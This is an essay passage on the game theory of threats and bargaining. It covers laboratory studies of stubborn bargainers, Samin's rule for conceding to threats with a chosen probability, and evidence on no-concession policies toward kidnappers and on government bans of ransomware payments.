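Delay also returns when one side is hiding something other than whether it is committed. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, study a buyer who doesn't know whether a seller's production costs are high or low. If the buyer offers a price between the two possible costs, a high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so he can hold out indefinitely even if he isn't committed. He then demands the whole surplus. A low-cost seller would like to pass for a high-cost one, and delay makes this unattractive. Even when committed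 bargainers are extremely rare, these delays remain substantial if the two costs are far enough apart and the seller is likely enough to have low costs. A blackmailer who doesn't know how much a target can raise has a similar problem, because a target that can pay has a reason to hold out like one that can't.

### Stubborn opponents in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether people imitate committed bargainers by having computers play the committed ones. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, had pairs of subjects state their demands once. If the demands clashed, the two repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. Subjects were much more likely to demand over half when some players were computers with a fixed demand.

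This is the imitation that Abreu and Gul predicted, but some subjects made aggressive demands too often and fought longer than the theory implies. Others opened with a demand low enough to be compatible with a stubborn opponent's. Some claimed only a third, which Embrey and colleagues attributed to a wish to avoid conflict. A threatener would do well against people like that whether or not it was committed.

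In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) let the bargainers change their demands. Their 392 subjects, students in Oslo and Copenhagen, took turns making offers while the amount to be divided shrank by 10% after each round. If both players were uncommitted and knew it, the first to make an offer should have asked for about 53%. In some sessions, each subject had a 25% chance of facing a computer that always demanded 70% and rejected anything less. The subjects knew this, but not which opponents were computers.

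Heggedal and colleagues also varied whether players could walk away. If either player did, each got a third of the original amount, reduced by 10% for every round that had passed. Accepting the computer's demand would leave a subject with only 30%, so an uncommitted player should walk away from it. Pretending to be the computer would then gain nothing. The next table shows the results from the sessions with computers, excluding the computers' own demands and matches.

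| | Nobody could walk away | Either player could walk away |
|---|---|---|
| First demands of exactly 70% | 45% | 13% |
| Average delay before the game ended | 1.6 rounds | 0.3 rounds |

Some subjects seem to have been stubborn by nature. Between 10% and 13% opened with demands above two thirds even when this made no sense for an uncommitted player, and they kept doing so in later games although opponents routinely rejected these demands. Subtracting these subjects from the 45% suggests that about a third of all subjects were imitating the computer.

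Subjects hardly imitated anyone when there were no computer players. About 11% demanded more than two thirds when nobody could walk away, and 10% did when subjects could. This is a little puzzling, because some people in these sessions were naturally stubborn, and uncommitted subjects could have copied them. Heggedal and colleagues think that subjects had no shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand, so demanding 70% did not signal commitment.

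People may also have felt less embarrassed about being greedy because their opponents could mistake them for computers. To test this, the researchers told subjects after each game whether their opponent had been human. The share who demanded 70% changed by less than one percentage point, so embarrassment probably played little part. Still, the researchers never measured what subjects believed about each other, and the evidence for their own explanation is indirect.

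If this is right, a threatener or a target that is hard to read also needs its opponent to already think that some agents are committed to this particular demand. A gang known for always asking for the same sum has this advantage, and so does a company in an industry where some firms are known never to pay. An agent that invents an unusual demand has to persuade its opponent from scratch.

Being able to walk away saved time in the experiment but very little money. The players still lost 11% of what they were dividing, only about two percentage points less than when nobody could leave. More than 80% of this loss came from people walking out, and some left even though they had been offered more than they would get by leaving. In the sessions with computers, the average demand that made people leave immediately was 65%, which would have given them 35%, compared with a third if they left. Many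 people apparently prefer an equal split of a smaller amount to an unfair share of a larger one, which makes them partly committed, like the fair-minded players in Torsell's model.

Targets of threats seldom have such a good alternative, because the threatener harms them if they try to leave, but some can create one. In the standard threat game, conceding lowers the target's payoff by 10. If a blackmail victim can reveal the secret herself, in her own words and at a loss of only 8, she will do that instead of conceding, even if she knows the blackmailer is committed. He then gains nothing by appearing committed and would do better to demand less.

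## Conceding with a chosen probability

The committed targets discussed so far either refuse every demand or fix in advance the most they will concede. A target can also commit to conceding at random, with a chosen probability. If that probability is just low enough, the threatener does slightly worse on average by threatening than by settling for a fair outcome. A threatener that knows this has no reason to threaten, and if a threat comes anyway, the target still has some chance of avoiding the harm.

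### From unfair bargains to random ones

Yudkowsky proposed a forerunner of this policy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play the prisoner's dilemma four times. Each scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always betray. One agent offers to cooperate in only three of the four rounds, which would give it 14 and its partner 9. The partner would rather have 9 than 8, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because if it accepts, everyone who can read its code will offer it the same deal.

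But suppose the other agent sincerely believes that a fair result would give it 13 and its partner 11. Yudkowsky suggested that the partner could safely accept a deal that gives the other agent 11 and the partner 10. Both get more than 8, and the other agent still gets less than the 12 it would have had under its partner's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by holding a more self-serving idea of fairness.

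This works only if somebody can find a deal that is a little worse for both sides, and a threatener usually offers just two options. A lottery between those options creates such a deal. In *planecrash*, a later work of online fiction, Yudkowsky describes children in an invented civilisation dividing 12 sweets. One child proposes a split, and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. A child who is offered 5, leaving 7 for the proposer, accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then averages slightly less than the 6 an even split would give. The children don't resent rejections, because they all follow the same rule and know that nobody is punishing them.

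Mikhail Samin applied the rule to threats in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024). This departed from Yudkowsky's 2013 definition of an unexploitable agent, which ruled out ever giving in to blackmail.

### The rule and three examples

Let *F* be the threatener's payoff from the fair outcome, *D* its payoff if the target concedes, and *L* its payoff if the target refuses. If the target concedes with probability *p*, the threatener averages *pD* + (1 − *p*)*L*. This is less than *F* when

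*p* < (*F* − *L*) / (*D* − *L*).

If the fair outcome is that nobody makes a threat, the right-hand side is the concession threshold.

| Game | *F* | *D* | *L* | Limit on conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 ultimatum game, offer of $4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Samin's game of Chicken | 2 | 5 | −100 | 102/105, or 97% |
| Standard threat game | 0 | 20 | −1 | 1/21, or 5% |

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects it. *Ultimatum game*, an article on the reference site Arbital, uses the example of a $4 offer out of $10. If the responder accepts with 83% probability, the proposer averages $4.98 and the responder $3.32. A responder who always rejected offers below $5 would get nothing from this offer.

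In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver gets −100 in a crash. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2, which Samin treats as fair. If a driver's opponent has committed to going straight, the driver should swerve with a probability just under 102/105, so that the opponent averages just under 2. The driver then averages about −3.8, compared with −100 if he never swerves.

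The target does much worse in the standard threat game. It can concede to only one threat in 21, so it averages −95.7 when threatened, hardly better than the −100 it would get by always refusing.

The target has to stay below the limit, because a threatener that does equally well whether or not it threatens has no reason not to. Readers of Yudkowsky's 2013 post discussed a variant by Stuart Armstrong that shows the problem. In it, each side gets what the other considers fair for it, so the two agents above would get 11 and 12 instead of 10 and 11. But neither agent's payoff depends on its own claim, so nothing discourages greedy or spiteful claims. The penalty rule for overlapping demands has the same weakness when the penalty is zero.

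### When randomising helps

The next table changes only the threatener's loss from a refused threat in the standard game.

| Threatener's loss if refused | Limit on conceding | Target's average if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | −95.7 |
| 20 | 50% | −55 |
| 100 | 83% | −25 |
| 1,000 | 98% | −11.8 |

When the threatener would lose a lot by doing the harm, even a small chance of refusal is enough to deter it, so the target can concede nearly every time. The target has to refuse almost every time if the threatener would lose almost nothing. The policy therefore helps least against threats of this second kind, which people also have the least reason not to make.

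Randomising also lets a target tolerate more mistakes by the threatener. Always refusing beats always conceding only if the threatener misreads fewer than 1 in 11 targets (9.1%). In the standard game, randomising raises that limit only to 9.5%. If the threatener loses 100 from a refusal and the target concedes just under 83% of the time, the limit rises to 2 in 7 (28.6%).

### Binding oneself to the dice

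A target that randomises still has to commit to following the result. Suppose it rolls dice when the threat arrives, and the result is to refuse. It would do better to concede anyway, and a threatener that expects this will treat it like any other target that concedes. In the standard game, the target needs a penalty of more than 90 for conceding when the result is to refuse. It would need the same penalty to commit to never conceding, so randomising reduces how often it suffers the harm but not how strong its commitment must be.

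It is also harder to convince the threatener of a chosen probability than of a flat refusal. Outsiders can check that a bank vault has a time lock, but they can't easily tell a target that concedes to one threat in 21 from one that concedes to one in ten. The difference matters because the threatener should threaten only the second. Even after 20 threats, a target that concedes a tenth of the time has a 39% chance of having conceded no more than once.

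One reader of Samin's post asked how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives. Someone in the discussion suggested publishing statistics about past responses instead of rolling dice in public. That might work for an organisation that receives hundreds of threats, but not for a person who expects only one and so has no statistics to publish.

### How people respond to low offers

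People in experiments sometimes reject low offers. The next table compares the rule with acceptance rates reported in *Ultimatum game*. The last column is calculated from those rates.

| Offer out of $10 | Rule's limit on accepting | People who accept | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
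| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People accept an offer of $4 about as often as the rule prescribes, but they reject lower offers much more often than it prescribes. But participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 about 92% of the time and $5 about 99% of the time. A proposer who faced only them would average $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5, so the slightly unfair offer would earn more.

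The article suggests that harshness makes sense when some people are too accommodating. If most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, offering $3 earns a proposer only $4.90 on average. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts $3 with 90% probability, the average rises above $5, and everyone starts receiving offers of $3. The others can prevent this by accepting $3 less often.

The same problem is worse for targets of threats. If 2% of targets in the standard game always concede and the threatener can't identify them, the limit for the rest drops from 4.8% to about 2.8%.

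### Disagreement about what is fair

The rule depends on a fair outcome but doesn't define one. Suppose a girl and a boy earn 12 sweets by solving a puzzle, and she puts in three units of effort while he puts in one. Dividing the sweets in proportion to effort gives her 9. If a unit of effort is as bad as a sweet is good, dividing the net gain equally gives her 7 and leaves each child 4 sweets better off. If she proposes 9 for herself and he thinks 7 is fair, under the rule he should accept with a probability just under 7/9. He then rejects her proposal more than a fifth of the time, and they lose all the sweets even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

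A small disagreement does little damage. A responder who considers $5 fair accepts an offer of $4.99 about 99.8% of the time, whereas a rigid responder would always reject it. Kokotajlo's two AI systems disagree about whether the first should get $67 or $50 of $100. If the first proposes to keep $67, the second accepts just under three quarters of the time, so the first averages about $50 and the second about $25. Together they lose about a quarter of the money on average, compared with half under the penalty rule.

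Disagreement does more damage when someone threatens serious harm. Suppose one man sincerely believes that another owes him money, and threatens him in a way that fits the standard threat game. The second man denies the debt, so he thinks it is fair to pay nothing and refuses 20 times out of 21. Each refusal leaves the second man with a payoff of −100, and the threatener may never understand why a request he considers reasonable keeps failing.

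*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the 2013 idea. Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, and the procedure picks an outcome acceptable to everyone that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Such an outcome exists if every agent has an acceptable response to whatever the others do and these responses fit together without sudden jumps. In one example, two agents would score 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every point an agent falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. Both end up with about 0.77.

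According to *Ultimatum game*, Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can both avoid waste and give agents no reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky's rule was a response to that proof, intended to waste as little as possible while still giving agents no reason to lie.

One reader of Samin's post worried that agents in complicated situations might disagree so widely about fairness that the rule would be almost as bad as never giving in. They could avoid this by revising their ideas of fairness after rejections, but then others might exploit their willingness to revise. Samin replied that children learning to play together might reasonably revise their ideas, but an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't. Refusing to revise protects the adult from exploitation but doesn't reduce the losses from disagreement.

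Safe Pareto improvements can also limit the damage, without requiring agreement about fairness. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues. If agents are transparent enough to each other, each can have its own reason to adopt a strategy that guarantees it at least its least preferred trade. If Kokotajlo's systems counted only their two demands as possible trades, this would guarantee them about $50 and $33, slightly more than the random rule. The result depends on assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify.

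### When the threatener's payoffs are unknown

To calculate the limit, the target needs to know what the threatener would gain and lose. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about this never to concede, and one that knows a little to concede only with a probability it is sure is low enough. For example, if the threatener's loss in the standard game could be anything from 1 to 100, a target that wants to deter every possible threatener must assume the loss is 1, and this uncertainty removes most of the benefit of randomising.

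The rule also gives the threatener an odd reason to exaggerate its own loss. If it would lose only 1 from a refusal but convinces the target that it would lose 100, the target concedes 83% of the time, and the threatener averages about 16.5. The target would still have to believe that the threatener would carry out the threat.

Reputation makes the true loss especially hard to estimate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a mafia member may gain respect by carrying out a threat, though it says that doing so probably harms most threateners' reputations. If the gain in respect exceeds the losses, the limit is negative and, as with a warning, no policy of refusal helps.

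The target can also try to reduce what the threatener gains from a concession. For example, it might pay a blackmailer and then tell his associates about the blackmail. If this reduced his gain in the standard game from 20 to 5, the target could concede to almost one threat in six. But the target would need a separate commitment to expose him after paying.

### If the threatener can ask again

Samin's readers found a way to exploit the rule when the proposer can make a second offer. The proposer first asks to keep $9 of the $10, which the responder accepts with probability just under 5/9. If the responder refuses, the proposer offers an even split. On average, the proposer gets about $7.22 and the responder $2.78.

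The responder has used the wrong value for *L*. Rejecting the first offer leaves the proposer with $5, not nothing, so the limit on the probability of accepting it is (5 − 5)/(9 − 5), which is zero. The responder should reject every unfair offer until the proposer's last one, and randomise only then. This is close to one of the replies in the discussion. Yudkowsky's 2013 post contains a similar warning about outside opportunities. Selling a customer half as many goods at a worse price doesn't discourage unfair demands if the customer can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

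The responder may not know which offer is final. A commenter pointed out that a buyer might come back with a better offer for an innocent reason, such as another deal falling through. A responder that has committed to rejecting any later unfair offer would miss some good trades, but one that will always reconsider can be exploited.

Threateners can also concede with a chosen probability, unless a refusal triggers the harm automatically. A threatener loses little by asking for too much at first if it can lower its demand after a refusal and does the harm only if the target rejects the last demand.

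### Boulders, robots and fields of grain

Samin recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if the target can't influence the stone. If stones got better treatment, people would have a reason to make themselves just as impossible to influence.

An obvious objection is that you should swerve if a boulder rolls towards your car. Samin replied that he meant players with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. He said an agent should swerve for a boulder that is there for purely natural reasons, and hold firm only against boulders that somebody created to influence it. Another commenter thought the agent to consider is whoever sent the boulder. For example, a company that sends a customer service employee with no authority to negotiate still benefits if the customer gives up.

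*Ultimatum game* makes a similar distinction between a robot and a field. If someone programs a robot to reject all offers below $9, a proposer should offer it $9 with a probability of at most 55%. A farmer, however, shouldn't reject a harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain. People seem to make this distinction too. The article cites a 2003 study by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, which found that responders are much more willing to accept $2 when the experimenter has prevented the proposer from offering more.

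The distinction is sensible but sometimes hard to apply. In Samin's game of Chicken, mistaking a sleeping driver for a committed one lowers the target's average only from −1 to about −3.8. In the standard threat game, a target that treats an unresponsive threatener as a strategic one averages −95.7, when conceding would have given it −10. Randomising keeps the loss from mistakes about fixed threateners small in Chicken, but barely reduces it when threateners give up little by threatening.

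### A rule without a derivation

*Ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from first principles, and a reader of Samin's post recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem. The formula for the limit is simple algebra and isn't in doubt, but there is no decision theory that specifies which outcome an agent should put in for *F* and why it should follow the rule.

Causal decision theory doesn't provide this, because a responder who follows it accepts $1. Under logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory, a responder can consider how its policy affects the offers it receives. But if the proposer makes the best response to that policy, the responder does best by rejecting everything below $9. It then gets $9, which isn't a fair split. When two such agents meet, each would like to be the one that insists on $9, and the theory doesn't determine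 which should give way. Yudkowsky resolves this impasse by adding an assumption about what is fair.

The assumption is fairly attractive because if everyone follows the rule, nobody gains by claiming more than others think is fair. But this doesn't show that agents would arrive at the rule independently. An agent could accept the arithmetic and still choose a different *F*.

### The threatener can randomise too

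The policy deters only threateners that adjust to it, so it doesn't remove the symmetry between committed threateners and committed targets. In a comment on *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, Samin predicted that smart agents would use his rule to solve the problem. DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, replied that a threatener might already have committed, expecting the target to follow some other policy.

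A threatener can also choose the probability that it carries out its threat. In the standard game, doing the harm after slightly more than a tenth of refusals is enough to make refusing worse than conceding. The threatener's average loss from a refusal then falls from 1 to about 0.1, assuming it gets 0 when it walks away. If the target still concedes to one threat in 21, the threatener gains about 0.86 per threat on average. To make the threat unprofitable again, the target must reduce its probability of conceding to about 1 in 201.

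If both sides committed to these policies without knowing about each other, the target would refuse nearly every threat but suffer the harm only about a tenth of the time. Its average payoff would be about −10, no worse than if it had conceded.

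## No-concession policies against kidnappers and ransomware

Governments that announce how they will respond to kidnappers usually state a fixed policy rather than a probability of conceding. The United States and the United Kingdom say that they never make concessions to terrorists, and officials usually defend this as a deterrent. Because these governments are trying to commit publicly, researchers can look for signs that kidnappers threatened others instead.

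### Hostages worth more than the pledge

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) describe it in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on security, and more spending makes an abduction more likely to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of taking a hostage and of winning a concession, and they attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, a hostage exchanged for a concession, or a hostage taken but no concession made.

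To put numbers on this, suppose a concession is worth 20 to the terrorists and an unpaid hostage loses them 1, as in the standard threat game, while a failed abduction loses them 10. If abductions fail with probability *θ* and the government concedes with probability *p*, attacking pays when

(1 − *θ*)(20*p* − (1 − *p*)) > 10*θ*.

If abductions never fail, the concession threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. It rises to about 25% if three in ten abductions fail, and to about 76% if six in ten do. Good security therefore makes up for a doubtful pledge not to concede. But if an unpaid hostage gives the terrorists publicity worth 5, instead of a loss of 1, even a pledge they fully believe deters them only if more than a third of abductions fail.

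The government has a problem too, because it makes the pledge before it knows who the hostage will be. Suppose it counts breaking the pledge as a loss of 50, from damage to its reputation and later kidnappings. It will refuse to pay for a hostage whose death it counts as a loss of 30, but pay for one whose death it counts as a loss of 100. If a tenth of abductions capture someone that valuable, the terrorists have a 10% chance of winning a concession, and attacking is worthwhile for them unless at least about a tenth of abductions fail. Terrorists who can choose their victims will do better by targeting people for whom the government would pay.

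Economists call such a pledge time-inconsistent because the government would want to make it before hostages are taken and break it afterwards. Sandler and Arce note that the Reagan administration traded arms for American hostages in 1985–86 despite its stated policy. Israel had a similar policy but was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974. To keep its pledge, a government would need a larger version of Schelling's bet, such as a constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment for conceding.

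According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge works only if the terrorists believe it, neither side lacks information, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and security is good enough to prevent successful abductions. The last condition seems too strict. A government whose security never failed would not need a pledge, and in the example, a pledge the terrorists believe is enough alone to deter them, as long as taking a hostage without winning a concession leaves them worse off.

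### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of victims: Americans and Britons, citizens of the other EU countries, and nationals of ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. The last two groups overlap, since most of the ten countries are in the EU. They modeled kidnappings as random events whose average monthly rate can jump at certain dates, and estimated how much that rate rises after kidnappers win concessions. They found that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

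In the RAND Corporation review *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) gives the share of cases in each group that ended in concessions.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU, excluding British | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

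These rates differ much less than the governments' announcements do. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions slightly more often for Americans than for nationals of the countries that reportedly pay, perhaps because other governments made some of the concessions. After 2001, they still won concessions for about one American in ten, which is more than enough to make a threat worthwhile in the standard threat game.

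Brandt and colleagues conclude that, by refusing to make concessions, the United States and the United Kingdom avoided an 87% increase in kidnappings of their citizens in 2001–2013. That figure compares the actual number with what their model predicts for governments that concede, so it doesn't mean that kidnappings fell. The prediction depends on the assumption that concessions caused the later kidnappings. A kidnapping group that is growing in a country with weak police will collect more ransoms and take more hostages, even if neither causes the other. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were then active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

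Some countries' experiences offer some support for the idea that concessions encourage kidnappers. Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and eventually 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Argentina's government refused to concede, so guerrillas turned to companies, whose ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The refusal may have protected officials but put executives at greater risk. Uruguay's government also refused, but kidnappings continued. Jenkins thinks the evidence that conceding encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits to being "on soft ground".

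The relationship may also be nonlinear. *Negotiating with Terrorists* analyses 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Moderate rates of successful negotiation increased later terrorism, but higher rates tended to reduce it. Perhaps groups that usually get what they want have less reason to continue. The study measures terrorism in general, so it doesn't show that a country could protect its own travellers by always paying. But its results make it risky to predict the effects of always conceding from data on countries that concede a fifth of the time.

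### Counting kidnapped Americans

The American policy dates from March 1973, when terrorists in Khartoum took two US diplomats hostage and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Answering a question at a press conference, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard this on the news and killed the diplomats hours later. Nixon's answer became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

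RAND researchers looked for a deterrent effect in the 1970s and found no persuasive evidence of one. Jenkins later revisited the question using the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database. It records 356 kidnapped Americans between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016.

These numbers are too small to settle much. At eight kidnappings a year, chance alone would often produce years with five or eleven. To be reasonably confident that a policy had reduced the rate by a fifth, researchers would need more than twenty years of data both before and after it. The database covers only about three years before the policy. Airports also introduced metal detectors in January 1973, which, according to Sandler and Arce, immediately led terrorists to switch from hijacking to kidnapping. So the number of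 kidnappings could have risen that year even if the new policy worked.

Comparing nationalities doesn't solve the problem, because Americans and Britons may be more common in dangerous places. The United States and Britain have the clearest policies of refusal and also the most victims in the database, which lists 149 British victims, 143 French and 108 German. But if ten times as many Americans as Germans were within kidnappers' reach, each American's risk would have been only a third of each German's.

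Jenkins also reviews a study by researchers at the think tank New America, who examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages from 2001 to 2016. They found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. This seems to conflict with Brandt and colleagues' estimate, but the New America researchers compared how often kidnappers take people of different nationalities, while Brandt and colleagues estimated how kidnappings change after concessions.

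### What the kidnappers knew, believed and wanted

Remote tribal groups, or individuals who were in some cases mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans. Jenkins doubts that these kidnappers understood the no-concession policy. Other kidnappers might know the policy but not the victim's nationality. In some countries, criminal gangs seize anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists.

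If a gang kidnaps any foreigner it finds on a road where one traveller in five is American and the rest come from the ten countries that reportedly pay, it can expect a concession about 21% of the time, based on concession rates for 2001–2013. With no Americans on the road, it could expect one about 24% of the time. American policy therefore makes kidnapping slightly less profitable, which benefits all travellers, but it gives Americans no special protection.

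Kidnappers who know the policy may not believe it. In the laboratory experiments on stubborn bargainers, subjects knew what share of their opponents were committed, while kidnappers have to judge from ambiguous cases. In 2014, for example, Qatar negotiated the release of Peter Theo Curtis, an American journalist held by al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate. Everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but Qatar had reportedly arranged ransoms for European hostages, so a kidnapper could reasonably suspect that somebody had paid.

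The US government's commitment doesn't bind the hostage's family or employer. The policy never prohibited private ransoms, and President Obama confirmed in 2015 that the government would not prosecute families for paying them. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the kidnappings, and Jenkins thinks most of these were criminal gangs that wanted cash. Such gangs don't care whether the money comes from the government or an insurance company.

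Some kidnappers also benefit when a government refuses their demands. Terrorists may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame a stubborn government. *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for political intimidation and propaganda. ISIS held 17 hostages in Syria for many months before it demanded any ransom, and a group like this may lose nothing when a government refuses.

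Jenkins concludes that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their organisations does the most to reduce kidnapping. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, but a high chance of severe punishment keeps such crimes down. Suppose a kidnapper is certain that the family will pay a ransom worth 20 to him. If he has a one-in-five chance of being arrested, and arrest would take away the ransom and leave him 100 worse off, he expects to lose 4 on average. Punishment can therefore deter him even when the target isn't committed to refusing, which a policy of refusal can't do.

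### What happens to the hostages

The harm that refusing concessions does to hostages is easier to see than the benefits. A 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins also reviews, found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. In the New America study, eight in ten EU hostages of jihadist groups went free, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans.

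Suppose a country that refuses concessions has 100 citizens kidnapped, and 47 of them die. If conceding would have led to 87% more kidnappings, which is Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate, there would have been 187 victims, and about 22 would have died at the death rate for other Westerners. So even if that estimate is right, refusing could lead to more deaths among hostages.

This comparison treats the whole difference in death rates as an effect of the policy, which is probably unfair. Jihadists are especially hostile to the United States and might kill many American hostages even if it paid. On these figures, refusal saves hostages' lives if at least a quarter of American hostages would have died under a policy of paying. The comparison also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy, and a count of hostage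 deaths doesn't include people killed with those guns.

### Ransomware comes with the harm already done

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Most ransomware gangs want money, which should make them easier to deter than terrorists. But the gang does much of the harm before it makes a demand. If the victim refuses, the gang loses little beyond the effort it has already spent, and it may still be able to sell the stolen data.

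Suppose that breaking into a network takes $5,000 worth of effort, locking the files takes another $1,000, and the ransom is $200,000. Before the break-in, an attack is worthwhile to a gang if the chance of payment is at least 3%. After the break-in, only the $1,000 is left to spend, so a 0.5% chance is enough. A policy of refusal therefore has to influence the gang before it breaks in, when it may not know whose network it is entering.

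Victims' current behaviour is far from either figure. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites an estimate by Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools, that fewer than 30% of victims paid in 2025. The estimate is uncertain because many victims never report an attack. But even if only 10% paid, the attack in the example would be very profitable.

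### Laws against paying

In 2022, North Carolina became the first US state to ban public bodies from paying ransomware demands, according to the National Governors Association's *The State of Ransomware*. The ban has no exceptions and covers state agencies, cities, counties and schools, according to The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022). Officials also may not communicate with the attackers, which makes it harder for them to give in but prevents them from stalling the attackers.

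Florida's ban took effect on 1 July 2022, and public bodies there must also report ransomware within 12 hours, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*. Mondaq's *Florida Follows North Carolina in Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Ransoms* notes that Florida, unlike North Carolina, appears to let officials talk to attackers. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024) had listed Tennessee as another state with restrictions by July 2024. Private companies in the United States are still generally free to pay.

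The United Kingdom is planning a broader ban. The government confirmed in July 2025 that it would go ahead, after nearly three quarters of respondents to a consultation supported the idea. By mid-2026 the plan seemed to have stalled, and Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that it was missing from the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation. On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced that the National Security Bill would include the ban. The ban would cover the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. Medium and large businesses would have to report attacks but could still pay. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*, the announcement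 gave no timetable and did not explain how the government would enforce the ban.

A legal ban helps with the problem in Lapan and Sandler's model because it adds a penalty for conceding, but the size of the penalty matters. A $1 million fine would not stop a council that could pay a $200,000 ransom to avoid $2 million of repairs, although officials may care more about breaking the law than about the fine. Zorz, citing the BBC, reports that organisations that break the British ban would face fines.

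Exceptions weaken the commitment where attackers have the most to gain. A bill in Pennsylvania would have allowed public bodies to pay ransoms if the governor declared a disaster. This exception is humane, but it gives gangs a reason to attack services important enough to cause a disaster. A hospital that can't treat patients is like a hostage so valuable that a government breaks its pledge not to pay. Even without a formal exception, attackers may expect ministers to find a way to pay when a hospital is in that position.

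### Would attackers go elsewhere?

Critics doubt that attackers will know about these laws before they attack, according to the law firm Connell Foley. Zorz reports that participants in a workshop at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, also doubted that a ban would deter attacks, because most attackers are opportunistic. A gang that attacks whichever networks it can enter cares about how likely the average victim is to pay. Suppose public bodies make up a tenth of victims and 20% of them pay, compared with 30% of other victims. A ban that every public body obeyed would lower the overall share that pays from 29% to 27%, which few gangs would notice.

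The change could be even smaller, because public bodies already seldom pay. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, which owns The Record, said that state bodies were among the victims least likely to pay in his data. Gangs that do choose their targets carefully might switch to private firms, which would help hospitals and councils but might not reduce the number of attacks.

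Brett Callow, of the security company Emsisoft, expects gangs to deliberately keep attacking states with bans. If attacks stopped there, other states would copy the bans, so the gangs share an interest in making the bans look useless. The crime boss threatens mayors who can't give in for the same reason. But a gang that attacks a non-paying council does all the work while the other gangs share the benefit, so each gang would prefer to leave the job to its rivals. Callow's prediction seems most plausible if a few large gangs dominate the business, or if attacking a council takes very little effort.

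A ban on ransom payments can also give attackers a second threat. Liska describes a school that pays secretly through a firm it hired to handle the attack. The gang then demands more money to keep quiet about the illegal payment. Conceding once has made the school easier to threaten, and a larger legal penalty would make the second threat stronger.

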